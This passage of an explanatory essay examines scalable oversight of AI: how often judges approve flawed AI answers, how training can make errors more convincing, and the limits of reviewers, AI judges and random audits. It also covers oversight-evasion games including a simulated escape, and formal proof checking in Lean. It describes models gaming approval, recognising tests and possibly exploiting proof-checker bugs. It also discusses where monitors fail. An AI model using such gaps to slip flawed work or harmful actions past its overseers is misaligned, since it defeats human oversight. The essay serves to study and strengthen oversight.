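Leike accepts several exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell what is in them without a laboratory. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. If reviewers suspect a program is dangerous, they can't run it to test it, so rewriting it might be easier than finding the flaw.

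An AI helper could still find flaws that human judges miss. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike points out that deciding whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it. The experiments on code review mostly support this. Developers who received a complete list of planted issues kept nearly all of them in their reviews.

But to approve work, a judge also needs some assurance that no errors were overlooked, which a helper's list of errors can't provide. Contractors with AI critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws in misleading summaries. So the assumption holds up well for confirming errors a helper reports, but poorly for ruling out errors it doesn't report.

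In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike is more optimistic than before about making AI safe, but reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a clear test of success. Anthropic's scalable oversight research had focused on such tasks for much of 2025. Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks with known answers don't benefit from reasoning, which would leave little for scalable oversight techniques to improve. Leike adds that people can still read and understand what current models produce, and that many present methods won't work the same way once people can't.

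### What training does to the errors that pass

Suppose 20% of an AI's answers are flawed. A judge approves 30% of the flawed answers and 95% of the sound ones. The share of approved answers that are flawed is:

Flawed share = f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b)

Here f is the share of all answers that are flawed, a is the share of flawed answers the judge approves, and b is the share of sound answers the judge approves. The share of approved answers that are flawed is then 0.06 / 0.82, or about 7%. If the flawed answers become more convincing and the judge approves 60% of them, that share rises to about 14%.

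| Flawed answers approved | Sound answers approved | All answers approved | Flawed share of approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 82% | 7.3% |
| 60% | 95% | 88% | 13.6% |
| 15% | 95% | 79% | 3.8% |

The developer sees only the third column. In the second row, approval rises by six points although no answer has improved. In the last row, a good critic halves the number of flawed answers that pass, and approval falls. A developer who judged progress by approval would prefer the second row.

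This can happen even if the judge stays equally good at spotting each kind of flaw. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 150 have obvious flaws and 50 have subtle ones, and the judge passes 10% of the first group and 90% of the second. Then 60 of the 200 flawed answers pass, or 30%. If training changes the mix to 75 obvious and 125 subtle flaws, 120 of the 200 pass, or 60%.

Training on the same judge's verdicts could also help a lot. If it turned all 150 obviously flawed answers into sound ones and left the subtle flaws unchanged, under 5% of approved answers would be flawed. The outcome depends on whether training replaces obvious errors with correct answers or with convincing errors. In the small models that Wen and colleagues trained, it mostly made the errors more convincing, but the size of this effect in current training is uncertain.

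### Slow judges and judges with blind spots

A gap in speed means people could find the errors but don't have time to read everything. The code review delays that Chen and Stratton measured are at least partly due to this kind of gap. Training can tolerate it better than a software company can, because a reward model learns from a sample of judgments and then scores the rest. According to Leike's 2022 essay, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training episodes. That is few enough episodes for people to have rated every one by hand.

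Checking a larger sample makes auditors more certain of their estimated error rate, but it doesn't close a gap in catch rate. If 5% of answers are flawed and auditors catch 40% of the flaws, they will report an error rate of about 2%, ignoring false alarms, no matter how many answers they read.

Adding reviewers helps if they miss different errors. Two people who each independently catch 60% of errors will together catch 84%. But suppose that no reviewer can detect 3 of every 10 errors, and each independently catches 6 of the other 7. Each still catches 60%, but two together catch only about 69%, and no number of reviewers can catch more than 70%. Slowing output has the same limit, since extra time helps only with errors that reviewers are able to find.

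The two gaps are connected because hurried reviewers miss errors they would otherwise see. A developer can tell them apart by giving some judges much more time on work with planted errors. If those judges catch more of the errors, speed was part of the problem.

### The cost of human judgment

Hiring more judges also costs money, and there may not be enough qualified people to hire. Catalini and colleagues argue that human capacity to verify work will replace intelligence as the main limit on economic growth. They divide work that is cheap to automate into work that people can afford to check and work that is too expensive to check. The first successful AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, were in the first group because users could judge the results in seconds. Long tasks done by AI agents increasingly fall into the second group.

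Competition then gives firms a reason to release unchecked work. The firm keeps the gains, while other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. AI developers may face the same incentive, because a developer that pays for months of careful judging will release its model later than a rival that doesn't.

The supply of capable checkers may also shrink. People learn to recognise mistakes partly by doing routine work, which AI is taking over. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* reports that employment fell by around 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI, a figure from research that Catalini and colleagues cite. Their theory would predict this fall, but it doesn't establish that there will be too few experts in ten years.

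The economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls the work of checking AI output a "verification tax" in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026). The net gain from AI is the time it saves on a draft minus the time people spend making sure the draft can be trusted. Frey adds that checking requires the same expertise the AI was supposed to replace.

These arguments treat checking as limited by human time, but AI can reduce the time needed, as it did by 26% for the law students who checked court files. Such savings may still be too small to keep up with faster production. If a task takes three hours to do and one to check, checking is 25% of the work. If AI cuts the time to do the task by 90% and the time to check it by 26%, the total falls from four hours to just over one, and checking makes up 71% of it. Any further gain then has to come mainly from faster checking.

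### Whether overseers keep up

Better models should make better helpers, but whether they improve fast enough depends on the task. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight. In debate, a judge had to choose the correct side. In the party game Mafia, five villagers had to identify a hidden opponent. In the third game, a reviewer looked for hidden behaviour in a program. In the fourth, a monitor tried to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

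The researchers rated each model with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The formula for the overseer's chance of winning is:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((E − O) / 400))

O is the overseer's score in the game, and E is the score of the model trying to evade it. The overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal and about a 9% chance when the evader leads by 400 points. The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general ability, as measured by a public chatbot ranking.

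In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, extra ability gave a bigger advantage to the model hiding a change than to the model looking for it. This was because the stronger models' hidden changes worked more often, not because they were harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues also studied a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Shorter steps make each one easier, but all of them have to succeed. Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeed together only 59% of the time. For a 400-point gap in general ability, the researchers estimated these success rates with the best number of steps:

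| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden behaviour in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right half the time in Debate, while random play almost never wins the other games, so Debate is not as far ahead as it looks.

The estimates extrapolate from lines fitted to simple games, in which models were instructed to act as adversaries. No people took part, so the figures don't apply directly to assisted human judges. The results are still a reason to test each kind of work separately, because greater general ability helped the overseer in some games and its opponent in others.

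### Letting AI check alone

If human judgment is too slow or expensive, AI can do all of the judging. Leike's 2026 essay describes how Anthropic tests its models' behaviour this way. One AI puts the model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another AI then judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly during 2025. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best available.

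AI judges can read everything, which removes the gap in speed, but they may share the tested model's blind spots. A reader replying to Leike's essay argued that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, and that a research field relying on many copies of one model would lose that protection. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Anthropic removed training data that had caused much of this test recognition in one of its models, and the model then recognised tests less often and behaved better.

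Planted errors can expose only the blind spots that people have thought to test for.

### Saving people for selected cases

Developers can also let AI decide most cases and send the rest to people. In the fact-checking experiments, this worked better than having either people or AI judge every case. But the software used the AI's own confidence to choose which cases to send to people, and an AI trained to win approval might express confidence in its errors too.

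Having people also review a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts would help. In the data from Jain and colleagues, about 8% of these verdicts were wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about eight mistakes. A reviewer who caught half of them would have clear evidence of a problem. Leike similarly wants capable systems to always have some chance of being reviewed by a human.

Random sampling is much less useful for catching rare but serious acts. If one of 10,000 actions is harmful and people review 1% of them, there is a 99% chance that nobody reviews the harmful one. A developer would need a separate way to identify actions that could do great damage, so that people could review them all.

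### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a computer can check an argument without judging how convincing it is. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so good writing can't hide a gap in the argument.

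Writing formal proofs used to be the obstacle. Formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, produced with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). At 100 pages a day, one person would need almost seven years to read that many. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

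They checked four things:

- The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. It came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this on their own machines.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- Every step of the proof is valid. Several separately written programs checked this.

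Only the first check depended on people's reading of the mathematics. Buzzard (2026), in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, shows how that check can go wrong. A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But zero is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, although nobody could prove it.

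A true statement that differs from the intended one is a greater risk, because its proof will pass a proof checker. When OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed that the theorem had been checked.

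Checking the statement of a formal proof can be a lot of work. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The definitions are far shorter than the whole proof, but the people checking them, like other reviewers, still have to notice what is wrong in a long text that an AI wrote.

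The checking software can contain errors too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI uncovered bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of finding a proof. Breitner had not seen an AI try this without being told to. He responded with a checker that has been formally proven unable to accept a false proof, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

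On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft, handwritten by Alessandro Masullo, of a proof of the same hypothesis. Readers using AI reported problems in it within hours. Assisted checking works best in cases like this, because mathematicians can examine each reported problem. But if the readers had found no problems, that would have been much weaker evidence that the proof was correct than a successful check in Lean.

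As Leike suggested in 2022, formal proof can help beyond mathematics by showing that a program has a certain property, but someone must first define that property precisely. This is feasible for a rule like "the program never opens files outside this folder". It is much harder for "this medical advice is sound" or "this research plan is honest", and developers rely on human judges most for that kind of work.

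### From the workplace to judging AI

Findings about how people pay attention at work probably carry over to training AI. People who judge AI will tend to anchor on a verdict they have already seen, they will be more likely to miss an error when errors are rare, and correct warnings won't help if they ignore them.

Catch rates measured in other workplaces are less likely to carry over to AI supervision. The errors in hospitals, courts and code reviews were mostly accidental or planted by experimenters. Accidental errors occur both where reviewers look and where they don't, but training that rewards approval favours errors where reviewers don't look, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. An AI that did intend to deceive its judges could also learn how they check and prepare for it. A workplace catch rate is therefore best treated as an optimistic estimate of the share of errors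 that judges would catch in an AI's work.

Genuine quotations are more robust than some other kinds of help. They helped people check facts and court files, and software can confirm that they are real. But an AI can mislead the judge by quoting selectively, so the judge also needs an opposing model with different goals, as in debate, to find the passages left out.

Developers also have advantages that hospitals and law firms lack. They can test the same model on thousands of cases with known answers and can replace judges who miss too many planted errors. False alarms may also do them less harm. A judge who approves only 15% of flawed answers and 70% of sound ones rejects a lot of good work, but only 5.1% of the approved answers are flawed, compared with 7.3% in the original example. A doctor or engineer would soon stop listening to a critic who raised so many false alarms, whereas a developer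 can generate more answers. This is safe only if the judge doesn't reject some kinds of sound answers more than others. If the judge keeps rejecting sound answers because they are unfamiliar, training will teach the AI to avoid them.
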